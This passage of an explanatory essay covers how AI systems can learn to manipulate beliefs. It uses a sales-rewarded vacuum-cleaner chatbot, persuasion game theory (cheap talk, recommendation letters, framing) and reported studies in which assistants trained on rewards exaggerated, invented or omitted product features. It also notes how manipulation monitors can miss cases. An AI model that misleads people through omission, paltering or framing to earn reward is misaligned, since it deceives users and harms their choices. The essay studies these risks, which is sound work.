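# Manipulation of beliefs by AI systems that learn to communicate, and how it can be governed

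## What is the concern about AI systems that learn to influence beliefs?

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as an AI system covertly steering what a user believes, feels or decides towards a goal that the user cannot see. Research on it draws on studies of chatbots and recommender systems, on philosophy, and on an older economic theory of communication between parties who want different things. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which AI could wear down a society's capacity to form accurate beliefs: persuasion and manipulation, people handing their thinking over to machines, and feedback loops between human and AI output.

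One concern is that people may use AI to manipulate others. Another is that AI systems may learn to manipulate people during training, even though nobody asked them to. An invented example shows how this could happen.

### A shopping assistant that earns reward for sales

An online shop puts a chatbot on its page for robot vacuum cleaners. The chatbot can read the full product record, while the customer sees a photograph and a price. One of the cleaners has strong suction and a battery that lasts twenty-five minutes. The customer has a large flat and wants a machine that will do all the floors in one go. The shop trains the chatbot on a single number: 1 if the conversation ends in a sale and 0 if it doesn't.

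The chatbot is the *sender*, the party that has relevant information and chooses what to communicate. The customer is the *receiver*, who gets the message and then acts. A *signalling policy* is the rule, possibly random, that maps the sender's information to a message. Examples are "mention the battery whenever it is short" and "never bring up the battery". The customer starts with a *prior belief*, say a 50% probability that the battery will last, and ends with a *posterior belief*, the probability she assigns after hearing the message. The 1 or 0 is the *reward*. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes behaviour more frequent when it leads to a higher reward.

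A sender and receiver have *misaligned interests* when they rank the receiver's possible actions differently in at least some situations. The chatbot is rewarded only if the customer buys. Buying is also best for her if the battery life is good, but if it is short, she does better not to buy.

### How reward alone produces a misleading message

Early in training the chatbot varies. When a customer asks about the cleaner with the short battery, it sometimes gives the run time and sometimes talks about suction, for no better reason than the randomness in how a language model picks its words. Suppose that 10 in 100 customers buy after hearing about the battery, and 40 in 100 buy when it never comes up. Write *p* for the share of conversations in which the chatbot leaves the battery out. Its average reward is

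0.4*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.3*p*

and this rises with *p* all the way to *p* = 1. The training procedure needs nothing more. Each sale nudges the chatbot towards whatever it said in that conversation. The conversations without the battery contain more sales, so silence about the battery becomes more common, and after enough rounds the chatbot almost never mentions it. Nobody wrote an instruction to hide anything. Nobody at the shop even needs to know that the battery matters. The customer's regret a week later has no place in the formula because the shop didn't put it there; a shop that subtracted returned goods from the reward would get a different sum.

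How badly this misleads the customer depends on how she interprets silence. Suppose half of the cleaners on sale have a good enough battery. If the chatbot always mentioned a short battery life, a customer who heard nothing about it could correctly raise her confidence that the battery was good enough from 50% to 100%. If the chatbot keeps quiet about good and bad batteries alike, silence carries no information, and her confidence should stay at 50%. A customer who still takes silence to mean that the battery is good enough will be wrong half the time. A customer who knew how the chatbot earned its reward would discount its silence, so the calculations above assume that customers don't realize this.

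An incentive of this sort does not guarantee the behaviour. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that a system may not act on an incentive because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because it learns another behaviour that works well enough. They also note that language models can learn to manipulate without a sales target, by imitating manipulative passages in the human writing they are trained on.

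In *RLHS*, the experiment closest to the vacuum cleaner example, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two small open language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as shopping assistants that could see product features the customer could not. A larger model played the customer and judged which of two conversations had served it better, so the training signal measured immediate satisfaction, not sales. In the main run, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' choices fell, eventually below zero, the value of buying nothing. The assistants exaggerated or invented good features and omitted or downplayed bad ones. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but it is little evidence of how often it does in real shops, because the customers were simulated and the models were of that age.

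An AI system can also leave things out by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which tests this idea on synthetic data, describes an assistant that prefers to ask about the attributes on which a profitable product excels. The customer answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from her answers, but she can still end up with a worse product because the assistant never asked about the attribute she cared about most.

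Chatbots can already influence commercial choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), chatbots were told to push randomly chosen e-books. Of the participants who used them, 61.2% picked a promoted title, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with the promoted titles near the top. The chatbots were following an instruction and had learned nothing from sales. A human shop assistant on commission can do much the same, but *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to treat AI persuasion separately: an AI system can adjust its approach to each reply and work in small steps over a long acquaintance, and no human reads more than a small fraction of the conversations.

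### Informing, persuading, deceiving, manipulating

The chatbot informs the customer if it only tells her that the cleaner's battery lasts twenty-five minutes, and persuades her if it argues that the cleaner is still a good buy because it recharges itself at its dock and finishes the flat by evening. Writers distinguish informing from persuading in different ways. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it, so informing is a kind of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues define it as influence on a belief or action that a person can, at least in theory, resist. They divide it into rational persuasion, which works through reason and evidence, and manipulation, which works through biases and mental shortcuts.

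Deceiving means causing a false belief. A chatbot that falsely claims a vacuum cleaner has two hours of battery life deceives by lying, but true statements can also deceive. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *paltering* for literally true statements meant to mislead, such as a pitch saying that an investment fund "has demonstrated strong returns" without mentioning its high risks. A chatbot that praises the vacuum cleaner's suction without mentioning its battery life does the same thing, whether or not it can be said to intend to mislead.

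Manipulation is an even broader category than deception. Carroll and colleagues and El-Sayed and colleagues both treat deception as a special case of it, since a sender can also exploit somebody's fear or guilt without creating a false belief. Coercion is not a form of manipulation, because it leaves a person only one acceptable option but does not impair her judgement.

### Three definitions of manipulation

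Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They set out four axes along which definitions differ, namely incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An *incentive* exists if the behaviour raises the reward in training. We can check for one by drawing a diagram with arrows from cause to effect and looking for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the system's reward. The vacuum-cleaner chatbot has such a path because its silence changes the customer's belief, the belief affects the purchase, and the purchase is the reward.

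*Intent* separates a systematic pattern from an accident. They say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about minds or moral status. Intent is also the hardest axis to measure. One proposal they review is to check whether the system had an alternative, can observe the result, foresees that its action causes the result, and benefits from it. The chatbot could have mentioned the battery, and the sale registers as its reward, but it is hard to establish from outside whether it foresees anything. A behavioural test would be to change the customers so that staying silent about the battery no longer leads to sales, and see whether the chatbot's policy changes. With continued training it surely would, though that may be more a result of the training than of any plan inside the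 chatbot.

*Covertness* is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if she accepts it and coerced if she doesn't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness only as a good proxy, one that backfires in some cases. *Harm*, on the account Carroll and colleagues cite, means that the person would on balance have been better off without the action. This is true of the customer with the large flat, so the opening case registers on all four axes, though intent is uncertain.

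A narrower and more exact approach tests for deception alone. Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to small games. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if three conditions hold together:

- the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision;
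- the receiver has a false belief about the proposition;
- the sender does not believe the proposition.

Belief and intention are defined here only in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition is false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to an alternative policy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

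One example of deception is a bluff. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat in front of an opponent who wants to attack only the weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The opponent attacks whoever retreats. A signaller that always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points, while an honest one, which retreats when weak and is attacked, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The opponent can't do better by attacking defenders, because nine in ten of them are strong. The bluff counts as deception because the opponent treats a weak signaller as strong but would attack if it knew the truth, and because the weak signaller would retreat if it were certain not to be attacked.

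The chatbot meets the same conditions. The proposition here is that the cleaner can do the whole flat on one charge. The customer buys as though it were true and would not buy if she saw that it was false. The chatbot's behaviour doesn't meet the test for believing it. If the sale were certain, the chatbot would lose nothing by mentioning the battery, so the purpose of its silence is to make the sale. Oddly, though, under the behavioural notion of belief, a customer who thinks the odds are 60:40 and takes a chance also "believes" the proposition, and so does one who never thought about batteries at all.

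Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from harmful manipulation by how each works on a person. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers relevant facts and sound reasons, while harmful manipulation deliberately circumvents or degrades the person's capacity to reason. Manipulation in this sense always does *process harm*, because it disrespects the person's deliberation. It also does *outcome harm* if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. The paper therefore measures *propensity*, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, separately from *efficacy*, how much people's beliefs and actions change, and finds that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

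The quiet chatbot is hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation. It isn't engaged in rational persuasion, since its goal is hidden and it withholds the most relevant fact. It is manipulating if leaving out the battery counts as misrepresenting information. That seems the natural reading, and El-Sayed and colleagues, whose framework Akbulut and colleagues build on, list cherry-picking among the features that contribute to persuasion. But omission isn't among the tactics that Akbulut and colleagues count, which are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, inducing doubt in one's surroundings, inducing doubt in one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Even the comparison group in their experiments, which flipped through information cards on a screen instead of talking to an AI, got a one-sided selection of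 arguments.

### Where the verdicts differ

Small changes to the case pull the definitions apart.

| What the chatbot does | Four axes | Causal test of deception | Rational persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned to skip the short battery; the customer buys and regrets it | Present on all four, intent uncertain | Deception | Manipulation if omission misrepresents; none of the eight tactics |
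| Same silence, but she lives in one room and the cleaner suits her | No harm | No deception, since the battery would not change her choice | Same process, no bad outcome |
| Skips the battery by chance on the first day of training | No intent | No deception, since the silence does not aim at the sale | Unclear, because the definition requires a deliberate act |
| States the run time, then plays on guilt about her child's dust allergy | Incentive present; covertness and harm arguable | No deception, since she believes nothing false | Manipulation, through an appeal to guilt |
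| States the run time and its sales target, then argues well | Incentive present, nothing covert | No deception | Rational persuasion |

The opening case of the quiet chatbot and the appeal to guilt matter most in practice, because each of the two stricter tests misses one of them. A monitor that checked for the eight tactics would miss the chatbot, and one that checked for false beliefs would miss the appeal to guilt. The definitions roughly agree that manipulation is influence that serves the sender by exploiting or bypassing the receiver's reasoning. That is adequate as a working definition, but it doesn't provide a way to measure manipulation.

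### The objection that all useful advice changes beliefs

A doctor, maths teacher or chatbot that never changed anyone's beliefs would be useless. If changing beliefs for a reward is manipulation, then every adviser who earns a fee is a manipulator. Some researchers more or less accept this conclusion and propose, as a precaution, classing all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues argue that an incentive to change beliefs is not enough to make a system manipulative. Their example is a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster. It has an incentive to change what students believe, because that is its purpose, and students can sensibly agree to it. On this account, whether influence is manipulative depends largely on whether people are aware of it and consent to it.

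This works well for the tutor and less well in the shop. The customer agreed to advice, but not to advice tuned to make her buy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) draws the line at covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective that the user never consented to and has no reason to suspect.

Teaching passes the causal test because it produces true beliefs. Sahbane and colleagues also show a drawback of banning all influence. In one of their games, the sender could earn points only by influencing the receiver's bet. It earned some points when the receiver bet correctly and, in about one round in ten, could earn more from a particular wrong bet. When they trained the sender with its influence on the receiver cut off, it could not deceive, but it also learned nothing useful.

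Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by asking whether the evidence would survive the person's own scrutiny. This principle is good but hard to apply. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is difficult to maintain in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound health research and shames the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

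The objection is strongest for omission, because every adviser leaves things out. A product record may have dozens of entries, and nobody wants to hear them all. A chatbot that doesn't mention the colour of the charging cable is doing its job. Leaving out the battery is different because knowing about it would have changed the purchase, and the chatbot learned to omit it for that reason. Of the three approaches, only the causal test checks both conditions directly. But it needs a reference policy that counts as honest, so somebody has to decide which facts an honest shop assistant would have mentioned.

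## How much can a sender gain when the receiver reasons correctly?

The vacuum-cleaner chatbot profited because its customers didn't know how it earned its reward. Suppose instead that the receiver knows what the sender wants and what its signalling policy is, and that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Economists have shown that in some cases the sender then gains nothing from its bias and would do better if she could simply trust it, while in others it can double its payoff even though she makes no mistake. Much depends on whether the sender can commit to a policy in advance.

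### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* is communication that is free to send and cannot be verified, where the sender has not committed to a signalling policy. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model. The sender observes a number and sends a message, and the receiver then picks an action that determines how well both of them do.

In the best-known version, the number θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver picks an action *y* and loses (*y* − θ)², so she wants *y* to equal θ. The sender loses (*y* − θ − *b*)², so it wants *y* to equal θ + *b*. The *bias* *b* measures how far apart their interests are. A garage is in roughly the sender's position when it knows how much work a car needs and would like the owner to order slightly more.

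The garage can't communicate the exact figure. If the owner believed whatever number she heard, the garage would report θ + *b*. An owner who expected this would subtract *b*, the garage would then add more, and so on. But a vaguer code can hold up. Let *b* = 0.1 and suppose the garage only ever says "low" or "high", switching from one to the other at a cut point *a*. When the owner hears "low", she knows that θ is between 0 and *a*, and her best action is the midpoint, *a*/2. When she hears "high", her best action is (1 + *a*)/2. The garage will keep to the code only if it is indifferent between the two words when θ is exactly *a*. Its ideal action at that point, *a* + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between her two actions:

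*a* + 0.1 = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2] = 1/4 + *a*/2

This gives *a* = 0.3, with actions of 0.15 and 0.65. At θ = 0.3 the garage wants an action of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. At θ = 0.29 it wants 0.39, which is closer to 0.15, so it says "low". At θ = 0.31 it says "high". Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, so this is an *equilibrium*.

Codes with more words have to meet the same condition at every cut, and working it through shows that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest interval has length *L*, the lengths of *N* intervals add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), and this sum has to equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

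2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

With *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the garage can use at most two. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process*, works out other cases: a bias of 0.05 allows at most three intervals, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one. A single interval means *babbling*, where the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Babbling is always an equilibrium, even if the two sides want exactly the same thing. The underlying theorem holds, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof and replaced it with a correct one.

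In the two-word equilibrium, the garage doesn't raise the owner's average action, which is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as if she could see θ for herself. The garage wants the average to be 0.1 higher, but she has already allowed for its bias. The vagueness also leaves both worse off. Her average loss is about 0.031, compared with 0 if she knew θ and 0.083 if she heard nothing. The garage's average loss is always *b*² = 0.01 higher than hers, so it loses 0.041 in the two-word equilibrium and would lose only 0.01 if it could be fully honest and have her believe it. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best one for both sides, judged before the sender learns θ, and that the receiver does better as their interests move closer together.

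Garrido-Merchán concludes that giving AI agents a bigger channel to talk to each other won't make their communication more precise as long as their rewards conflict. This follows if training ends in an equilibrium of the game, which should be checked by experiment.

Unlike the garage's claims, many claims can be checked. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, where a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A receiver who reasons correctly is hard to exploit in that setting too. If the vacuum-cleaner chatbot could prove that a battery was good, it would do so whenever that was true. A customer who knew this would take silence as a sign of a short battery life, so the chatbot would gain nothing by staying silent.

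### The recommendation letter

In *Bayesian persuasion*, unlike in cheap talk, the sender can make a binding promise. In the model introduced in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the sender commits to a signalling policy before it learns anything, and the receiver knows the policy. The sender then observes the facts and draws a message according to the policy, and the receiver sees the message, works out her posterior belief and picks the action that is best for her (Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues, 2024, *Markov Persuasion Processes*). If two actions are equally good for her, the usual assumption is that she picks the one the sender prefers.

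Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. A recommendation letter has the same structure and easier numbers. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) uses a version in which one student in three is strong, and only the professor knows which students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 if she hires a strong student, loses 1 if she hires a weak one, and gets 0 if she hires nobody. The professor gains 1 for every hire, strong or weak.

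Without a letter, hiring a student would earn the recruiter 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so she hires nobody, and she and the professor both get 0. If the professor recommends only the strong students, the recruiter hires exactly those students and both get 1/3.

He can do better. Let him recommend every strong student, and each weak student with probability *q*. When the recruiter reads a recommendation, her belief that the student is strong becomes

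(1/3) / (1/3 + 2*q*/3) = 1/(1 + 2*q*)

The recruiter is willing to hire a recommended student if the chance that the student is strong is at least one half. This holds as long as *q*, the chance that the professor recommends a weak student, is no greater than 1/2. The professor's payoff is the share of students he recommends, 1/3 + 2*q*/3, which rises with *q*, so he picks *q* = 1/2. If ten of thirty students are strong, he recommends all ten and ten of the twenty weak ones, and the recruiter hires all those he recommends. His payoff is 2/3, twice what he gets from full disclosure. Hers is (10 − 10)/30 = 0.

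The limit on *q* is an example of an *obedience constraint*, the condition that following the recommendation is at least as good for the receiver as any other action, given what the recommendation reveals. To check it for a recommended action, take each possible state and multiply its prior probability, the chance that the policy recommends the action there, and the receiver's gain from that action over some alternative. The sum must not be negative for any alternative. For "hire" in the letter game, this means

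(1/3 × 1 × 1) + (2/3 × *q* × −1) ≥ 0

which again gives *q* ≤ 1/2. "Don't hire" passes easily, because every student without a recommendation is weak. Looking only at policies that recommend actions loses nothing. A professor could write letters with five grades of praise, but for each grade the recruiter would either hire or not, so he could just as well have written "hire" or "don't hire".

In Sreenivas and Larson's version of the constraint, following the advice must earn the receiver at least as much as she could earn on her own. Better information of her own therefore protects her, because it forces the sender to be more honest. Suppose the recruiter has to choose between the professor's letters and a test of her own that earns her 1/6 per student. The professor can then recommend at most a quarter of the weak students. If he recommends that many, he gets 1/2 per student and she gets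 1/6.

They also had two learning agents play the letter game, and the sender came close to the optimal policy by trial and error.

### What commitment is worth

The professor's 2/3 depends on his promise. If he could write each letter as he pleased, he would recommend weak students too, since a recommendation does him no harm and might get them hired. The recruiter would then learn nothing from his letters and hire nobody. A cleverer code wouldn't help, because if one wording led to more hires than another, he would use it for every student. Without commitment, both get 0, the same as with no letters.

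Commitment would also have helped the garage. Its loss is always the owner's loss plus a constant, so the best policy it could commit to is complete honesty. The professor, however, commits to a policy that recommends half of the weak students. The policies differ because the garage wants an action that changes with the truth but is slightly too high, while the professor wants the same action whatever the truth is. Both have misaligned interests, so the power to commit does not by itself make a sender honest or dishonest.

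The professor's gain also depends on hiring being all or nothing. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the sender may gain if the receiver's action isn't linear in her beliefs. If the recruiter instead offered a number of hours equal to her confidence in the student, the professor's average payoff would equal the recruiter's average confidence. No policy can change that average, as the next calculation shows.

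### Why the recruiter's beliefs are right on average

Two thirds of students get a recommendation, and the recruiter is 50% confident in each of them. The other third get none, and she correctly puts their chance of being strong at 0. Her average confidence is therefore

2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3

which is the true share of strong students. This holds for any signalling policy, provided that the receiver knows the policy and starts from the right prior. Messages can spread her beliefs out in both directions but can't shift the average.

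The same fact proves that the professor can't get more than 2/3 of the students hired. The recruiter's belief must be at least 1/2 for each student hired, and the beliefs have to average 1/3. If more than 2/3 were hired, the average would exceed 1/3 even if the belief about every rejected student were 0. The professor's best policy therefore leaves the recruiter's belief at 0 for the rejected students and at exactly 1/2 for the others. In the prosecutor's case, where 30% of defendants are guilty, the same reasoning gives convictions for 60% of defendants.

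The recruiter is also no worse off than she would be with no letters. She can always ignore them and hire nobody, so she follows them only if she expects to do at least as well. Out of every thirty students, she makes ten bad hires, but ten good ones offset them. She does lose the 1/3 that an honest professor would have given her.

This guarantee assumes that the recruiter can tell when the advice is worth following. Bacchiocchi and colleagues study a sender that starts out knowing nothing about what its receivers want. It has to learn this from a stream of new receivers, who don't know what they want either and simply follow its recommendations. They prove that no such sender can satisfy the obedience constraint in every round. With their algorithm, the total violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average violation shrinks towards zero, but some early receivers get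 advice they would have done better to ignore.

### Is this manipulation?

There is a good argument that this isn't manipulation, because the recruiter knows what the professor wants and how he decides whom to recommend. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes throughout that receivers understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally. Nothing is covert, and on Carroll and colleagues' account manipulation probably requires covertness. A letter that leaves the recruiter 50% confident gives her the right level of confidence. She is like someone who has accepted a hard bargain and would lose nothing by walking away.

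On the other hand, the professor knows which students are weak, could easily tell the recruiter, and chooses a policy that hides this from her exactly when telling her would prevent a hire. Garrido-Merchán calls the best policy "a calibrated lie". It would probably also count as deception under the causal test that Sahbane and colleagues use. When the recruiter hires a weak student, she acts as she would if she knew the student was strong, and she would have acted differently had she known the truth. The professor knows the truth and writes the letter to get the student hired. But the recruiter thinks the student is equally likely to be weak or strong, so she believes the student is strong only in the test's loose behavioural sense.

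Whether the letters are accurate depends on what "recommended" means. If it means that the student is strong, ten of the twenty letters contain a false statement, even though the recruiter isn't fooled by them. All twenty are accurate if it means only that the student belongs to a group in which half the students are strong.

Under the working definition, the letter policy is not manipulation, because it works through the recruiter's reasoning and would fail if she wrongly distrusted every letter. It may still be unfair, though any duty the professor has to be candid doesn't come from the mathematics. The conclusion that the policy isn't manipulation also depends on a condition that is hard to meet, which is that the professor follows a consistent policy and the recruiter knows what it is. An AI developer could meet the first part more easily than a professor, since a deployed model applies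 the same learned policy to every customer until the next update, but the customers would still have to know the policy.

### Receivers who ignore how information was selected

If the recruiter instead takes every recommendation as truthful, she is certain that each recommended student is strong. The professor can then recommend all thirty students, and she hires them all. His payoff rises from 2/3 to 1, while hers falls to 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, which is worse than if she had never seen a letter. Her average confidence is 100%, although only a third of the students are strong, so her beliefs are no longer right on average. The obedience constraint no longer protects her, because she checks the advice against a policy that the professor isn't using.

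A receiver can make a similar mistake when every statement is true. Suppose each student has done two projects, each independently good with probability 1/2, and the professor encloses one with the application, always choosing a good one if there is one. A recruiter who sees a good project and ignores how the professor picked it thinks the other has a 1/2 chance of being good too. The real chance is 1/3, because at least one project is good in three quarters of cases and both are good in one quarter.

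*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that picks out a few facts about a case for a human receiver to look at. A *sophisticated* receiver draws conclusions from both the facts and the algorithm's choice of them. A *naive* receiver updates on the facts alone, as if somebody had chosen them without looking at the case. Guo and Spiess expect real people to be a mixture of the two.

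A naive receiver can do far worse than a sophisticated one even when the algorithm is designed to help both. In one of their examples, a case has two features and the algorithm may show only one. Suppose the first feature is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The algorithm shows the first feature if the two add up to an odd number and the second otherwise. A sophisticated receiver who sees that the first feature is 1 knows that the sum is odd, so the second must be 0. She can always work out both features exactly. A naive receiver ignores what the choice of feature reveals. When she sees the first feature, which happens half the time, she guesses 4.5 for the second and is off by 4.5. When she sees the second, she guesses 0.5 for the first and is off by 0.5. Her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always shown her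 the second feature. So a policy designed for receivers who understand it can mislead those who don't, even without a conflict of interest.

Leaving facts out can also help a naive reader. Guo and Spiess used data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul to test how well a simulated reader could estimate a home's price and other characteristics. On a scale where 1 is the error with no information, the reader's error was 0.236 when it saw all 43 available features and 0.160 when it saw ten features picked for each home. The algorithm that picked them knew the true price and chose the features that would bring the reader closest to the truth. Guo and Spiess leave misaligned interests to future work, but they point out that a designer whose interests differ from the reader's could deceive by leaving out the most relevant facts without misstating any.

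Suppose that in the letter game a share *n* of recruiters are credulous, the rest are sceptics who know the professor's policy, and he has to use the same policy for everyone. If he recommends half of the weak students, he gets 2/3, because both kinds of recruiter hire everyone he recommends. If he recommends all students, he gets *n*, because only the credulous still hire. He therefore recommends only half of the weak students unless more than two thirds of recruiters are credulous. Up to that point, the presence of sceptics protects the credulous, who break even. The protection disappears if he can tell the two kinds apart and write them different letters. A professor would struggle to do this, but a chatbot can adjust what it says to each customer's replies.

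### Framing

A receiver can also understand the policy perfectly but start from the wrong prior belief. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) defines *framing* as a message, such as a slogan for a whole line of clothing, that changes the receiver's prior belief but doesn't depend on the facts of the case. The receiver then updates correctly from her altered prior.

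Suppose the professor opens every letter with warm words about his department, and this raises the recruiter's prior from 1/3 to 0.4, though the true share of strong students is still 1/3. He can now recommend up to two thirds of the weak students, and a recommendation will still leave her at least 50% confident that a student is strong. He gets 1/3 + (2/3 × 2/3) = 7/9 of the students hired, and she loses 1/9 on average. If he could raise her prior to 1/2, she would hire everyone, and he would do as well as with the recruiter who believes every letter.

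| Situation | Weak students recommended | Recruiter's confidence in a recommended student | Share who are really strong | Professor's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | None | 100% | 100% | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| No commitment | All | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Best committed policy | Half | 50% | 50% | 2/3 | 0 |
| Same, with her prior framed up to 0.4 | Two thirds | 50% | 43% | 7/9 | −1/9 |
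| She takes every letter as truthful | All | 100% | 33% | 1 | −1/3 |

The recruiter loses money in just those cases where her confidence is higher than it should be.

Even a tiny shift in the receiver's prior can matter if the sender's policy is already fixed. Dütting and colleagues give an example with a prosecutor and a judge, and its numbers also fit the recommendation letter. If the true share of strong students is 0.33, and the professor has committed to recommending half of the weak ones, a recommendation leaves the recruiter 49.6% confident that the student is strong, and she hires nobody. If framing lifts her prior from 0.33 to 1/3, she hires everyone he recommends, and his payoff jumps from 0 to about 0.66. If he could adjust his policy, he would get 0.66 without framing by recommending slightly fewer weak students. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps disappear in general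 when the sender can choose both the framing and the policy. They also show that finding the best framing for a fixed policy is computationally intractable in the worst case, while good combinations of framing and policy are easier to find.

They then tried the combined approach with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, on an invented outdoor-clothing brand. One language model wrote slogans and product descriptions, another estimated what a style-conscious customer would believe after reading them, a third scored them for accuracy, and a standard solver worked out the best policy for offering discounts. Over successive rounds, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 found text that scored higher than the starting text, which came from a real company. There is little evidence that this would work on people. GPT-5.2 closely estimated the beliefs of 55 participants who judged the original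 text, but nobody showed the improved text to human readers, so its advantage was measured only with a language model's estimates of what they would believe.

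## What do senders learn when they are trained only on their own reward?

Unlike the professor in the letter game, who could calculate his best policy, a learning agent has to find one by trial and error, often while the receiver is learning too. Three studies tested this with small agents, each a simple network or a table of numbers with a limited set of messages. Their results apply to these games and training methods, and don't show what language models would do. In one study, senders trained only on their own reward learned to send messages that the receiver ignored. Senders did well only when something else in the set-up gave the receiver a reason to listen.

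### Learning to write letters

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the *Markov signalling game*, which extends persuasion over many steps. At each step, the sender sees the whole situation and the receiver sees part of it. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts, and the action determines their rewards and the next situation. The sender can't act itself, and messages have no direct effect on anyone's reward, so it can gain only by changing what the receiver does. The sender makes no promise about its signalling policy.

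A standard way to train such a sender is *policy gradient*, which makes a message more likely if a high reward followed it. Lin and colleagues propose a different update, the *signalling gradient*, which also takes account of how the receiver responds. It adjusts the sender in proportion to the average of

*W*(*s*, *a*) × [∇ log φ(*m* | *s*, *o*) + ∇ log π(*a* | *o*, *m*)]

Here *s* is the situation, *o* is what the receiver can see of it, *m* is the message and *a* is the receiver's action. φ is the sender's signalling policy and π is the receiver's policy for choosing actions. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which to change the sender's parameters so that the quantity after it rises fastest. The parts of the formula do the following:

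- *W*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the sender can expect from then on if the receiver takes action *a* in situation *s*. It sets the strength of the push.
- ∇ log φ makes the sender more likely to send the same message in the same situation.
- ∇ log π changes the message so that the receiver becomes more likely to repeat its action.

Suppose the professor recommends a weak student and the recruiter hires the student, so *W* is 1. The φ term makes the professor more likely to recommend weak students, and the π term pushes his message towards whatever makes the recruiter more likely to hire. If the recruiter doesn't hire the student, *W* is 0 and the round has no effect.

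Lin and colleagues call the ordinary policy gradient biased because it lacks the π term, but whether it is biased depends on the set-up. If the sender picks its message from a fixed list and the receiver's policy stays the same, the π term is zero and the ordinary gradient is correct. The term matters if the message can vary smoothly with the sender's parameters, as it does in their training procedure. It would also matter if the sender took account of how its messages change what the receiver learns, but they leave this effect to future work.

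The signalling gradient also requires access to the receiver's network during training. Lin and colleagues argue that a sender trained with one such receiver should then be able to persuade other rational receivers. A shop can't access its customers' minds in this way, but it could train its sender on simulated customers, like those in the shopping-assistant experiment by Liang and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues tested five training methods on the letter game, running each at least 15 times. One student in three was strong, and the sender could send a 0 or a 1, neither of which meant anything at the start. The recruiter was also a learning agent, trained on its own reward. One method, DIAL, comes from research on agents that share a goal. It passes feedback from the receiver back into the sender's network and ignores the sender's own reward.

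| Training method | What shapes the sender's policy | Result | Professor's and recruiter's payoffs in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Its own reward | Messages ignored, no hiring | 0 and 0 |
| Signalling gradient | Its own reward and the receiver's response | Messages ignored, no hiring | 0 and 0 |
| DIAL | The receiver's reward | Honest letters | 1/3 and 1/3 |
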